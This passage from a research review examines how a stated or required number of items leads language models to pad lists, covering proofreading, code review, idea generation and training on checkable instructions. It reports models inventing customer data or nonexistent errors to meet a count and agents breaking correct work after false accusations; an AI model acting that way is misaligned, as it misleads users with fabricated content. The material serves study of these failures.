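On the tickets, none of the Claude models invented anything in any format. Sonnet always refused to make up a customer's words, though it had made up a crowd's views nine times in ten. Usman suggests that training may lead models to treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than inventing a summary of a crowd's views. The ticket form also required an exact quotation, which makes the lack of a transcript hard to overlook. Either way, a model's rate of invention on one kind of form is a poor guide to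 its rate on another.

According to Usman, only a leading closed model with an escape option avoided both invented data and answers that software can't read.

Developers have to add that option themselves. According to OpenAI's guide to structured output, a schema must mark every field as required, but a developer can make a field optional in effect by also allowing null. The service reports refusals in a separate field, but the guide describes that field only for safety refusals, not for missing evidence. The guide also now lists minItems as supported, although Geng and colleagues found it missing from OpenAI's service around the end of 2024. Developers can therefore enforce a minimum list length on OpenAI's closed models. Neither Usman nor Barali and Paudel tested those models with an enforced minimum.

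## Telling a model how many errors to find

The forms in Usman's experiment required a minimum number of items. A prompt can also state a number as if it were a fact, as in "This text contains exactly six grammatical errors". If the text has only four, the statement creates two forced slots. Yang tested how models respond to true and false statements of this kind.

### The proofreading experiment

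The passages came from essays by learners of English, which annotators had corrected for a research competition in 2014. Yang divided the essays into blocks of four sentences and sampled blocks with three to seven marked errors. After collecting the models' answers, Yang found that 20 of the 143 blocks ran from one essay into the next, and removed them without looking at the answers. The remaining 123 passages averaged 4.9 marked errors.

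Six models read every passage under five prompts:

- **No cue:** the prompt asked whether the text had any grammatical errors and, if so, to list them.
- **Errors exist:** it said that the text contained errors, without saying how many.
- **True number:** it gave the exact number the annotator had marked.
- **Two too many:** it overstated that number by two.
- **Two too few:** it understated that number by two.

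Each model answered each prompt once per passage, which gave 3,690 answers. The table shows how many more errors the models reported, on average, than the annotator had marked. The last column shows how much the number of reported errors rose when the number stated in the prompt rose by four, from two too few to two too many.

| Model | No cue | Errors exist | True number | Two too many | Two too few | Rise |
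|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 | 3.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 | 3.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 | 0.14 |

The GPT and Claude models followed the stated number closely. When the prompt gave the higher false number instead of the lower one, the number of errors they reported rose by 82% to 94% of the difference. When the stated number was too high, 93% to 100% of their answers repeated it exactly. They followed it slightly less closely when it was too low, and sometimes listed more errors than the prompt said there were.

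Telling models only that errors existed had much less effect. It clearly raised the number of errors reported for just two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by about 0.6 each. The large changes therefore came from telling models how many errors to find.

### When a stated number shortens the list

Overstating the count by two shortened GPT-5.4's lists from an average of about twelve entries to seven. It also shortened Claude Sonnet 4.6's lists by an average of one entry compared with no cue, but lengthened GPT-4o's by 0.8 entries and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 1.8. An inflated count can add or remove padding, depending on how many entries the model would have listed without it.

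Some of GPT-5.4's extra entries may have been reasonable corrections. One annotator marked the errors, and another careful reader might have marked more.

If the prompt gives too low a number, the model can leave out real errors. One passage included the phrases "would have took" and "intesively use". When the prompt gave no number, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed eleven problems, including both of these. When the prompt said there were exactly two errors, it listed "took" and a missing plural, and left out the misspelled "intesively".

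### Why Gemini's steadiness is hard to interpret

The Gemini models never repeated the overstated number, but they reported too few errors under every prompt. On a passage with three marked errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed two when the prompt said there were five. It missed "This approaches", a real error that it could have added without padding. Yang points out that the experiment doesn't show whether these models ignored the number or were reluctant to report more errors.

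A second version of the experiment suggests that the Gemini models' steadiness depends on the setup. Yang asked the models for a corrected passage as well as a list, and raised the limit on answer length from 800 tokens to 1,400. Stating the true number then brought the Gemini models' reported totals closer to the number in the answer list, most noticeably for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 800-token limit may have cut some of their earlier answers short, particularly if hidden reasoning used up part of it, but Yang did not test this.

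### What GPT-4o added to reach six

GPT-4o's answers about one passage show how a list can match the stated number better while becoming less accurate. The annotator had marked four errors:

- "no problem" should be "no problems"
- "theirselves" should be "themselves"
- "lowly" should be "badly"
- "may lead to depression" needs "this" before it

With no cue, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". To reach six, it added four complaints about a space before a comma or full stop, and one about "a" before "depression", where the passage has no "a". It still missed the other three errors, two of which are in the same sentence as "theirselves".

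Precision was therefore 1/6 and recall 1/4, which together give the F1 of 0.2 mentioned earlier, compared with a Count-F1 of 0.8.

Yang describes the spaces as nonexistent, and the passage printed in the paper has none, but the text GPT-4o received may have had them. The competition's data files put a space before each punctuation mark, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged spacing in a different passage, with no number in its prompt. If the spaces were there, GPT-4o padded its list with a real quirk of the file format that it had not reported when the prompt gave no number.

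Yang chose this passage as the clearest failure, so scores for all 123 passages help show how typical it was. A program searched each entry for quoted words and checked whether they overlapped with an error the annotator had marked. When the prompt gave the true number of errors, the GPT and Claude lists were about as long as the answer lists, but only about 20% to 51% of their entries overlapped with a marked error. The models therefore had many real errors left to find.

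When the stated number rose to two more than the correct count, these four models added about two entries per passage. Estimates derived from the published scores suggest that few of the added entries produced new matches: about 5% for GPT-5.4, 14% for GPT-4o, 20% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These estimates are rough and probably too low, because the program could not locate about a fifth of all entries in the text and counted those as wrong. They still suggest that most of the added entries were not errors the annotator had marked.

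### A matching total without much better corrections

Asking for a corrected passage allowed a better check, because a program could compare it with the original and extract every change. Yang compared these changes with two annotators' corrections, using for each sentence the annotator who agreed more with the model.

Stating the true number of errors raised Count-F1 by an average of 0.22 on 83 passages, but raised the score for the corrections themselves by only 0.04. The difference was clearest for GPT-5.4, whose Count-F1 rose from 0.58 to a perfect 1.00 while its correction score rose from 0.48 to 0.55. Stating the number helped the model produce a list of the right length, but did little to help it find the errors.

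The Gemini models left the corrected passage out of about a quarter to four-fifths of their answers, depending on the prompt. Yang scored each missing passage as if the model had corrected nothing, which affects the averages. The GPT and Claude models left the passage out of only three of their 1,660 answers. For those four models, Count-F1 rose by about 0.25 and the correction score by about 0.04, so missing passages do not explain the gap between the two increases.

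The overstated number did little harm to the corrected passages. Compared with no cue, it changed the correction scores of the GPT and Claude models by between −0.03 and +0.08. GPT-5.4 improved the most, perhaps because the number limited its tendency to overcorrect. A false entry in the list need not lead to a false correction. For example, if the list includes a space that isn't in the text, there is nothing to change. Padding may therefore matter more to a teacher who reads the list of errors than to a writer who only uses the corrected text.

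Some real evaluations also reveal how many errors to expect. Yang gives the example of a 2024 competition on finding errors in clinical notes. Every note had either one error or none, and the organisers' own GPT-4 prompt stated this. That is a sensible description of the task, but a score based on the number of errors would then partly measure whether the model followed the prompt.

Yang's results have other limits. The false error counts were always off by two, so the study can't show whether models would follow a more extreme claim, such as twenty errors in four sentences. The passages were all learner English, and each model answered each prompt only once.

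### Whether this is anchoring

Yang calls the effect *anchoring*, a term from psychology for the way people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Yang uses the word only to describe the behaviour and does not claim to have found its cause. The models could also have been following an instruction or copying a number from the prompt into the answer.

The comparison with human anchoring is imperfect because standard anchoring tests use a number that has nothing to do with the question. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), for example, includes tasks that introduce an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. Yang's prompts presented the number as a fact about the passage, so there was some reason for a model to rely on it.

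People who are anchored also tend to adjust away from the number, but not far enough. When the number was too high, the GPT and Claude models usually didn't adjust at all, which looks more like accepting or obeying the statement than making a biased estimate. A better test of anchoring would be to call the text "passage 6" without saying how many errors it had. If the models still tended to report closer to six errors, neither trust in the user nor obedience could easily explain it.

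Confidence may also matter. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes Owusu and Feldman's earlier finding that models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while unsure models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. If so, a false error count should have the most influence on passages where the model is unsure what counts as an error, though Yang did not measure confidence.

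### Asking for an explanation and a fix in code review

A false claim of errors can lead a model to find fault even if the claim gives no number. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports tests in which a user falsely accused AI agents of faulty work. In up to 60% of runs, the agents then damaged work that was already correct. Some stronger models did this even after retrieving evidence that the work was sound.

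A milder version of this pressure occurs in code review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether a short Python program met a written requirement. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

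The fullest prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4o rejected correct programs from 26.2% to 73.2% on one set of tasks and from 35.9% to 87.9% on another. The other models' rates generally changed less, and asking only for an explanation sometimes lowered them. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its answer, but more when it also had to supply a fix.

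Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these false rejections. Almost half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task did not state. Like GPT-4o's complaint about "a" before "depression", these explanations describe a specific fault that does not exist.

These prompts call for a fault only if the model has already answered no, and they don't specify a number of faults. A model that approves a correct program can leave the rest blank, so it doesn't have to supply a fault. The results show that asking for more criticism can make a model more critical, but they can't show what would happen if a prompt required three bugs.

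### A replication with corrected labels

The size of the effect in code review is also uncertain, because some programs labelled correct were incorrect. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and checked the labels.

The original test code for the largest set of tasks defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. That set also contained only 91 different requirements, repeated to make 533 pairs of programs. One wrong label could therefore count against a model several times. Farrag ran the missing checks, used stricter tests where they existed, and counted each program once. After that audit, further inspection still found 79 faulty programs among the 424 labelled correct.

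The table shows the average share of "correct" programs that the models rejected:

| Models and labels | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, labels after further inspection | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The fuller prompt raised false rejection by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7) on the audited labels, but by only 2.2 points on the final labels. The second figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so faulty programs that every model accepted could still be labelled correct.

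Most of the drop from the original study can't be due to the labels, since the newer models rejected far fewer programs even with the original labels. The models, settings and dates changed together, so Farrag could not say which mattered most. In two pairs of models from the same company, the stronger model was less affected. The fuller prompt raised false rejection by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

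The audit also shows that correct criticism can be miscounted as padding. A check of rejected programs confirmed that 39 more were faulty, and at least one model had correctly named the fault in 29 of them. The original labels would have counted those answers as invented criticism. Yang's answer lists may contain similar cases, particularly among the long lists that GPT-5.4 wrote with no cue.

Asking for more criticism also produced useful fixes. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. Farrag estimates that in 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the fuller prompt would cause about two more false alarms and provide about nine working repairs. A team that reads the repairs might accept that trade, but a team that uses only the verdict would get the extra false alarms without benefiting from the repairs.

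### Requested numbers of bugs or objections

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of bugs, objections or weaknesses that a prompt requests in code review or peer review. Several studies are similar, but each one keeps the number fixed, specifies no number, or applies one only after the model has answered.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 test cases, each a scientific paper with one serious error inserted. Xi and colleagues asked models to list up to ten suspicious excerpts, with the most important first. GPT-5 included the error among its first three excerpts in 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%. Longer lists can therefore be useful when a real error is hard to find. But the score does not penalise wrong excerpts, and the study did not test other limits, so it can't show how much padding a request for ten would cause.

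The reviewing prompt in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked for at most five criticisms and explicitly allowed the model to give none. All three models received the same prompt for all 82 papers, so the effect of the limit is unknown. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models write and score comments on code changes, then kept only the highest-scoring ones. This limit applies after the comments are written, so it gives the model no quota to fill.

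In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how long an AI reviewer searched for problems. Making about three times as many calls to the model raised the average number of criticisms in a review of a research paper from 17.6 to 21.9. The share of reviews with a major criticism that was unsupported or too broad rose from 15.5% to 17.3%, a difference of about five papers out of 271, which could be chance. Using the same amount of computation to check existing criticisms before looking for new ones cut the share to 8.1%. Other AI models judged the criticisms, and those models may share some of the reviewer's mistakes.

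Asking for a fixed number of bugs could be especially risky in large programs, where real bugs exist but models struggle to find them. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find and fix as many bugs as possible in 100 software projects, which had an average of about 41 known bugs each. The best agent fixed 4.7% of them, or about two per project. If a user asked that agent for ten bugs, the project would usually contain enough, but the agent might have to guess most of them. The benchmark does not count false bug reports, so it can't show whether agents would guess or stop.

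Jin and Chen's programs, with Farrag's corrected labels, would suit a direct test. A researcher could ask a model for one bug, three bugs or no particular number in each program, and require an input that triggers each bug it reports. Running the program on those inputs would expose many invented bugs without relying on another model to judge them. Asking for three bugs in a program that has one would show whether models invent the other two, split the real bug into several entries, or report only one.

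## Reasons, examples and ideas with no answer key

A computer can't test five reasons to learn the piano, ten examples of good customer service or twenty ideas for a school fundraiser the way it can test a reported bug by running the program. Few items in these lists are simply false, but some are better than others. Padding here is mostly weak items and earlier points repeated in different words.

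### Why a falling average does not prove padding

Suppose someone asks a model for reasons to move to a particular town, and would find a reason useful if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The model gives five reasons, which score 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2, in that order.

| Reasons requested | Average value | Useful reasons | Padding | Best reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
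| 5 | 5.6 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The third reason lowers the average value from 8.5 to 7.7, but the asker would still want it because its own value is 6. Only the last two reasons are padding.

Any list that runs from best to worst has a falling average, even if every item is good, because each new item is worth less than the average of the items before it. If five reasons are worth 9, 8, 7, 6 and 6, the first two average 8.5 and all five average 7.2. An item is padding only if it is worth less than the asker's threshold, so with a threshold of 5, none of these reasons is padding.

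A rising average can hide padding in the same way. If the model listed the reason worth 3 first, then the ones worth 9 and 8, the average would rise from 3 to 6.7 even though the weak reason was still in the list.

The request for five reasons may not have caused the two weak ones in the example either, since the model might have listed all five if the prompt had asked for "some reasons".

The example also assumes that a longer list starts with the same reasons as a shorter one. A model asked for five might split "cheap housing and low taxes" into two reasons, or start with a different one. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked small open models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about moral dilemmas and social questions, starting with the values each model favoured most. They used the order to estimate how strongly each model favoured values such as honesty and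 privacy. The estimates from lists of 10 and 20 matched each other more closely than they matched those from lists of 5. Asking for more arguments may therefore change which ones come first, though some of the mismatch could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Quality from the first item to the last

There is some evidence that open-ended lists get worse as they go on. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models open-ended questions, such as one asking for a very simple way to remember the formula for tangent. Their standard prompt was to list all the valid answers the model could. They then scored each answer separately with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer.

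Average quality fell and scores varied more as the lists went on. The prompt did not ask for a particular number of answers, so a quota can't have caused this decline. The results don't show how many answers were too weak to be useful, because a reward model's score doesn't show whether an answer would meet an asker's threshold.

Average quality was higher when the prompt asked for just one answer, but collecting single answers gave less variety. Liu and colleagues compared the approaches by *diversity coverage*, which adds up the quality of all the distinct answers in a set and divides by the highest total possible for a set of that size. With 50 answers per question, the best overall model scored 23.8% when it listed all 50 at once, 19.7% when it gave two at a time, and 18.5% when it gave one.

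Padding can raise this score. If the budget is five answers and a perfect answer is worth 10, the five reasons for moving to the town score 28 out of 50, or 56%. The three useful ones alone would score 46%. Padding may also have raised scores in the experiment. The model with the best overall coverage on questions from user chats was a version of OLMo 2 with only a billion parameters. On the test questions, it gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0. Choosing a model at random for each question gave 27.8 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.7, but lower coverage.

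Not every study finds that longer lists are worse. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found that a single request for *n* candidate answers gave more varied answers than separate requests did, with comparable quality. This suggests that asking for several answers at once need not lower their overall quality, though later candidates in the list could still have been worse than earlier ones.

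### Repetition in long lists of ideas

Long lists of ideas also tend to contain repeats. Several studies have counted the distinct ideas, some in much longer lists than most people would ask for.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. The researchers then converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the *cosine similarity* between ideas, which has a maximum of 1. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, and eventually the number of distinct ideas stopped growing.

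Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, found much less repetition on a different task. They asked GPT-4 for products that could sell to college students for less than about $50, and collected roughly 1,200 ideas per session in batches of 30. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, compared with 11.7% when the prompt told the model to draft short titles, make them bolder and more different, and only then write descriptions. The second prompt gave more varied ideas at first, but its advantage disappeared by about 750 to 800 ideas.

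Ecologists can estimate how many fish a pond holds from how often they catch the same fish twice. Meincke and colleagues used repeated ideas in a similar way, and estimated that the basic prompt could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas and the longer prompt about 4,700. Their figures fit the following formula, in which *N* is the number of ideas generated, *U* is the number of distinct ones among them, and *T* is the total number of distinct ideas available:

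*U* = *T* × (1 − e^(−*N*/*T*))

For the basic prompt, 4,000 ideas would include about 2,450 distinct ones, or twelve times as many as Si and colleagues found. The formula assumes that every idea is equally likely, which is only roughly true. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from different prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times.

The two studies used different models, subjects and similarity software, so neither gives a general limit on how many ideas a model has. The similarity scores also depend partly on wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, different products whose descriptions scored 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. The research ideas in the study by Si and colleagues all followed one template, which may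 have made some of them look more alike than they were.

Someone who wants twenty ideas is unlikely to reach either limit. But ideas can also become less and less relevant to the request over a long session. In early tests by Meincke and colleagues, this happened unless the prompt kept restating that the products were for college students.

Deng and colleagues avoided the wording problem by sorting ideas into categories. They collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They gave each idea one label for the kind of fitness it concerned, one for the psychological need it served, and one for the form of the product, such as an app or a piece of clothing. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of labels, and GPT-4o's covered 89.

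Most of that gap came from how much sessions differed from one another, rather than from lists running out of new ideas. Over ten ideas, people added an average of 1.020 new labels per idea, out of a possible three, and GPT-4o added 1.023. But GPT-4o's sessions started much more alike. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 labels on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. A single idea has three labels, so ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions often started with almost the same product. The researchers requested the ideas one at a time, so the experiment can't show whether asking for ten at once would have produced weaker ones.

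Lists of examples show the same repetition between sessions. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) gave four models 100 prompts such as "Name 10 Shakespeare plays" and ran each prompt 100 times. A hundred lists of ten contain 1,000 entries, but the median number of different items for each prompt ranged from 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31 for Amazon's Nova Pro. Any one of those lists could still contain ten different, correct examples.

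A model that keeps giving the same examples may still be able to give others. Putting an unrelated random word before the prompt raised the median for Gemma 3 4B from 18 to 35. In the fitness experiment, assigning each GPT-4o session a different ordinary persona, such as a newly hired software engineer, raised the number of label combinations from 89 to 208, the same number as for people. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that five rewordings of a prompt all made models' answers more varied across 12 topics. The most effective rewording produced answers about 26% shorter than the original prompt, so the extra variety didn't come from longer answers.

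These results suggest that models can often produce more good examples than they usually do. Asking for twenty examples instead of ten might bring out some of those before it leads to padding. None of these experiments tested that directly.

### When a large quota makes sense

Someone who plans to choose one idea and discard the rest has good reason to ask for many. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that the success of a search for new products depends on the best idea, not the average one. A poor idea does little harm because the company can throw it away. The best idea tends to be better when there are more ideas, when their average quality is higher, and when their quality varies more.

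The list of reasons for moving to a town doesn't show this benefit because its best item comes first. Suppose instead that each distinct idea has a 1 in 200 chance of being outstanding, regardless of its position. A list of 20 distinct ideas then has about a 10% chance of including an outstanding one, and a list of 200 has about a 63% chance. The chance is still about 63% for a list of 4,000 that contains only 200 distinct ideas, but 4,000 distinct ideas would almost certainly include an outstanding one.

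Experiments by Terwiesch and colleagues show that asking for many ideas can still produce good ones. They compared 200 product ideas from a 2021 business-school class with 200 from GPT-4. Half of the GPT-4 ideas came from the same prompt the students received, and half from a version that added six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age people in the United States rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and the researchers converted the ratings to probabilities.

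| Source of ideas | Number of ideas | Average purchase probability | Ideas in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 |
| GPT-4, students' prompt | 100 | 46.4% | 15 |
| GPT-4, prompt with examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 |

To check whether presentation affected the ratings, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. The ratings did not noticeably change, so the advantage seems to lie in the ideas. But they didn't compare large requests with small ones, so the table can't show whether ideas near the end of a long list were weaker than those near the start.

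They did test whether a larger collection covers a wider range of ideas. For each student idea, they measured the distance to the most similar GPT-4o idea. As the number of GPT-4o ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 with no sign of levelling off, so the extra ideas were still covering new areas.

However, ideas in new areas aren't always better. In the comparison with GPT-4, the students' ideas that were furthest from any AI idea tended to have lower purchase ratings. The researchers didn't collect ratings for the additional 900 GPT-4o ideas, so the experiment can't show whether the best idea improved.

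Asking for many ideas at once can also reduce repetition. GPT-4o's ideas had a diversity score of 0.452 when 100 ideas came from 100 separate sessions, and 0.679 when they were requested 100 at a time. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity, so higher is more diverse. A model writing a long list has its earlier ideas in the text it is continuing. Separate sessions each start afresh and tend to produce the same common ideas, so a person who asks for only one idea will probably get one that many others have already received. Meincke and colleagues noticed that the most common ideas often came early in a response, and suggested that longer requests might therefore help.

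### Choosing from a long list

The case for a large quota depends on the asker being able to recognise the best item. Someone who can't tell good reasons from bad ones is in effect picking at random, so the average matters to them. A random choice from the first three reasons for moving to the town is worth 7.7 on average, but one from all five is worth only 5.6.

Si and colleagues found that even experts had difficulty choosing good research ideas. They took the ideas that reviewers had scored in the top and bottom quarters and tested how well other judges could tell the two groups apart. A separate group of expert reviewers was right 56.1% of the time and the best AI judge 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

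The choice of judge also affected which ideas survived. One of the researchers picked 49 ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the AI judge's top 49. The hand-picked ideas scored 0.66 points higher overall than ideas from human experts on a ten-point scale. The AI judge's picks scored 0.24 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are from 2024, and newer models may be better judges. Still, the results show that generating more ideas isn't enough without a judge that can pick out the good ones.

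Long lists also take time to read. At half a minute per idea, 100 ideas take 50 minutes. A company looking for its next product may gladly spend that time, but someone choosing a birthday present may prefer five decent suggestions.

### When every item counts

Large quotas are harder to justify when the person asking uses the whole list, because nobody discards the weak items. A charity may print all five reasons in a letter to donors, a teacher may hand out all ten examples, and a manager may assign someone to follow up all twenty suggestions.

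Suppose that using each of the same five reasons takes up 5 points' worth of time, attention or credibility, so that a reason worth exactly 5 is barely worth including. After subtracting those 5 points, the reasons contribute 4, 3, 1, −2 and −3. The first three add up to 8, but all five add up to only 3, which is less than the first reason alone.

| How the asker uses the list | Value of three reasons | Value of five reasons |
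|---|---|---|
| Picks the best one | 9 | 9 |
| Picks one at random | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Uses all of them, at a cost of 5 each | 8 | 3 |

The three rows measure different things, so the meaningful comparison is between the columns. For someone who can spot the best reason, the extra two only add reading time. They do the most damage when the asker uses every reason in the list.

A weak item may also mislead a reader who judges a list by its length. Five reasons for moving can look like a stronger case than three, even if the last two add almost nothing. And a weak example may teach the wrong lesson, because a student who receives ten examples of irony will reasonably assume that all ten are good. The idea-generation studies didn't measure these harms, because in their setting somebody would choose the best ideas later.

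Users can sometimes limit the damage by saying how they will use the list. A weak item does little harm when the request is "Give me twenty ideas, and I'll choose one," but more when it is "Give me the reasons I should put in this letter."

### People who list many examples or reasons

People also find it hard to fill a long list, and the difficulty can affect their judgement. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, even though they had come up with more examples. They seemed to take the difficulty of finding twelve as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

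Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found a similar effect with explanations. Once people know how an event turned out, they often feel that the outcome was predictable. A common remedy is to think of ways it could have turned out differently. But people who had to list many alternatives found the actual outcome more inevitable, apparently because the alternatives were hard to come up with.

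Both studies varied the requested number, as the tests of padding in AI lists did. The parallel is only partial because each study's main result was a judgement people made after writing the list, not the quality of the items. A model might produce a poor twelfth example whether or not anything like difficulty affects its later answers.

People who struggle to think of a tenth reason get a warning that good reasons are running out. A reader who gets ten reasons from a model within seconds misses that warning, and may take the full list as a sign that there were plenty. If so, reading a long list could have the opposite effect from writing one. These two studies can't confirm that, because the participants in both made their own lists.

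### The experiment that is missing

No published test appears to vary how many reasons or arguments a model has to give and rate each one for quality. Nair and Wang varied the number, but they studied which values the arguments expressed. They had GPT-4o judge how specific the arguments were, but used the results to compare values, not to check whether later arguments were worse. Every version of their prompt also specified a number. Liu and colleagues rated each answer, but their prompt asked for as many answers as possible, except when it asked for one or two.

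The rating method described earlier, in which people judge shuffled items against a preset threshold, would provide most of what a direct test needs. The experimenter could ask several models the same questions with no number specified and with requests for 3, 5, 10 and 20 reasons, running each prompt several times.

The questions should differ in how many good answers they have. There are probably dozens of good reasons to exercise regularly, but far fewer to choose one brand of table salt over another. Before testing the models, the experimenter could collect reasons from many people, remove repeats, and keep those that pass the threshold. The number left would be a rough stand-in for the true count, *n*. If a requested number causes padding the same way it does in extraction, weak reasons should become much more common once the request exceeds that number. On questions with plenty of good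 answers, asking for ten should add mostly useful reasons.

Raters would also need to match reasons across lists, because a list of five passable reasons may contain only the three from a shorter list, with two of them split in half.

Comparing items in the same position across lists of different lengths could help explain any decline in quality. If the fifth reason in a list of five is usually worse than the fifth in a list of twenty, the model may be placing good reasons later in longer lists, or ending lists with a weak item whatever their length. If the two are equally good and quality drops only around the eighth reason, the model is more likely to be running out of good reasons.

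Finally, the experimenter could give the lists to two groups of readers. One group would choose a single reason, and the other would write a short persuasive letter using every reason. Other people could then rate the chosen reasons and the letters. The best choices might come from much longer lists than the best letters.

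## Why models meet the count, and training that could change it

Experiments so far show that a requested number often changes what a model lists, but not why. Several causes are possible, and they would produce different results, so existing evidence already counts against some of them on particular tasks.

### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Obedience: training rewarded the model for following instructions that a program can check | Short lists grow to exactly the minimum, and a maximum adds nothing |
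| Anchoring: any number in the prompt pulls the length towards it | A maximum, or even an irrelevant number, also lengthens short lists |
| Customary lengths: the model imitates the lists of three, five or ten that are common in its training text | Lists cluster at those lengths even without a number, and a request for seven may drift towards five or ten |
| Preference for length: training favoured longer or list-shaped answers | Lists run too long even without a number |
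| Exhausted knowledge: the model runs out of items it can reliably recall | Errors start at about the same item whatever number the prompt requests |

Obedience to the prompt is the explanation that best fits the extraction results. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, stating a minimum in the prompt mostly lengthened short lists to exactly *k* items, while stating a maximum of the same size left over-count almost unchanged. Most of the models wrote shorter lists when the prompt added that fewer items were fine, so those models were able to stop earlier.

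Anchoring may still play a part. The phrase "up to *k*" sets only a maximum, yet it increased the share of lists with exactly *k* entries. But a model might treat "up to three" as a polite request for three, in which case it would again be following instructions. Yang's false error counts don't distinguish between these explanations, because the prompts presented them as facts.

A preference for length could explain why about a third of the extraction lists were too long when the prompt gave no number, but not why overstating the number of errors made GPT-5.4's lists shorter. Running out of knowledge can't explain padding in extraction, because the document supplies every true item.

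The explanation that models imitate customary list lengths is the hardest to judge, because the main experiments asked for one, three, five or 25 items and not for less customary numbers such as four or seven. If models meet a minimum of four or seven as often as a minimum of five, imitation is probably not the main cause.

### How checkable instructions became a training target

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. The prompts use 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can check, such as mentioning the keyword "AI" at least three times, writing an exact number of bullet points, or highlighting a minimum number of sections.

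This kind of checking takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But the program checks only whether an answer follows the rule, so "AI AI AI" would satisfy the keyword instruction.

Developers have since used such programs for training as well as testing. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes a model whose training used IFEval's checker. An answer scored 1 if it followed every checkable instruction and 0 otherwise.

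One of its examples asks for tips on managing stress, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker receives the number of bullets and the word limit, but nothing it could use to judge the tips. IFEval's bullet rule requires an exact number, so unless the developers changed it, four good tips would earn no reward even though the prompt allows them.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced 58 new rules in the IFBench benchmark. One rule requires the answer to mention at least a certain number of different people's names. They checked the prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model couldn't satisfy both the request and the added rule. That makes the test fairer, but it also removes conflicts like the one in Alan's email, so a high score doesn't show what a model will do when *k* exceeds *n*.

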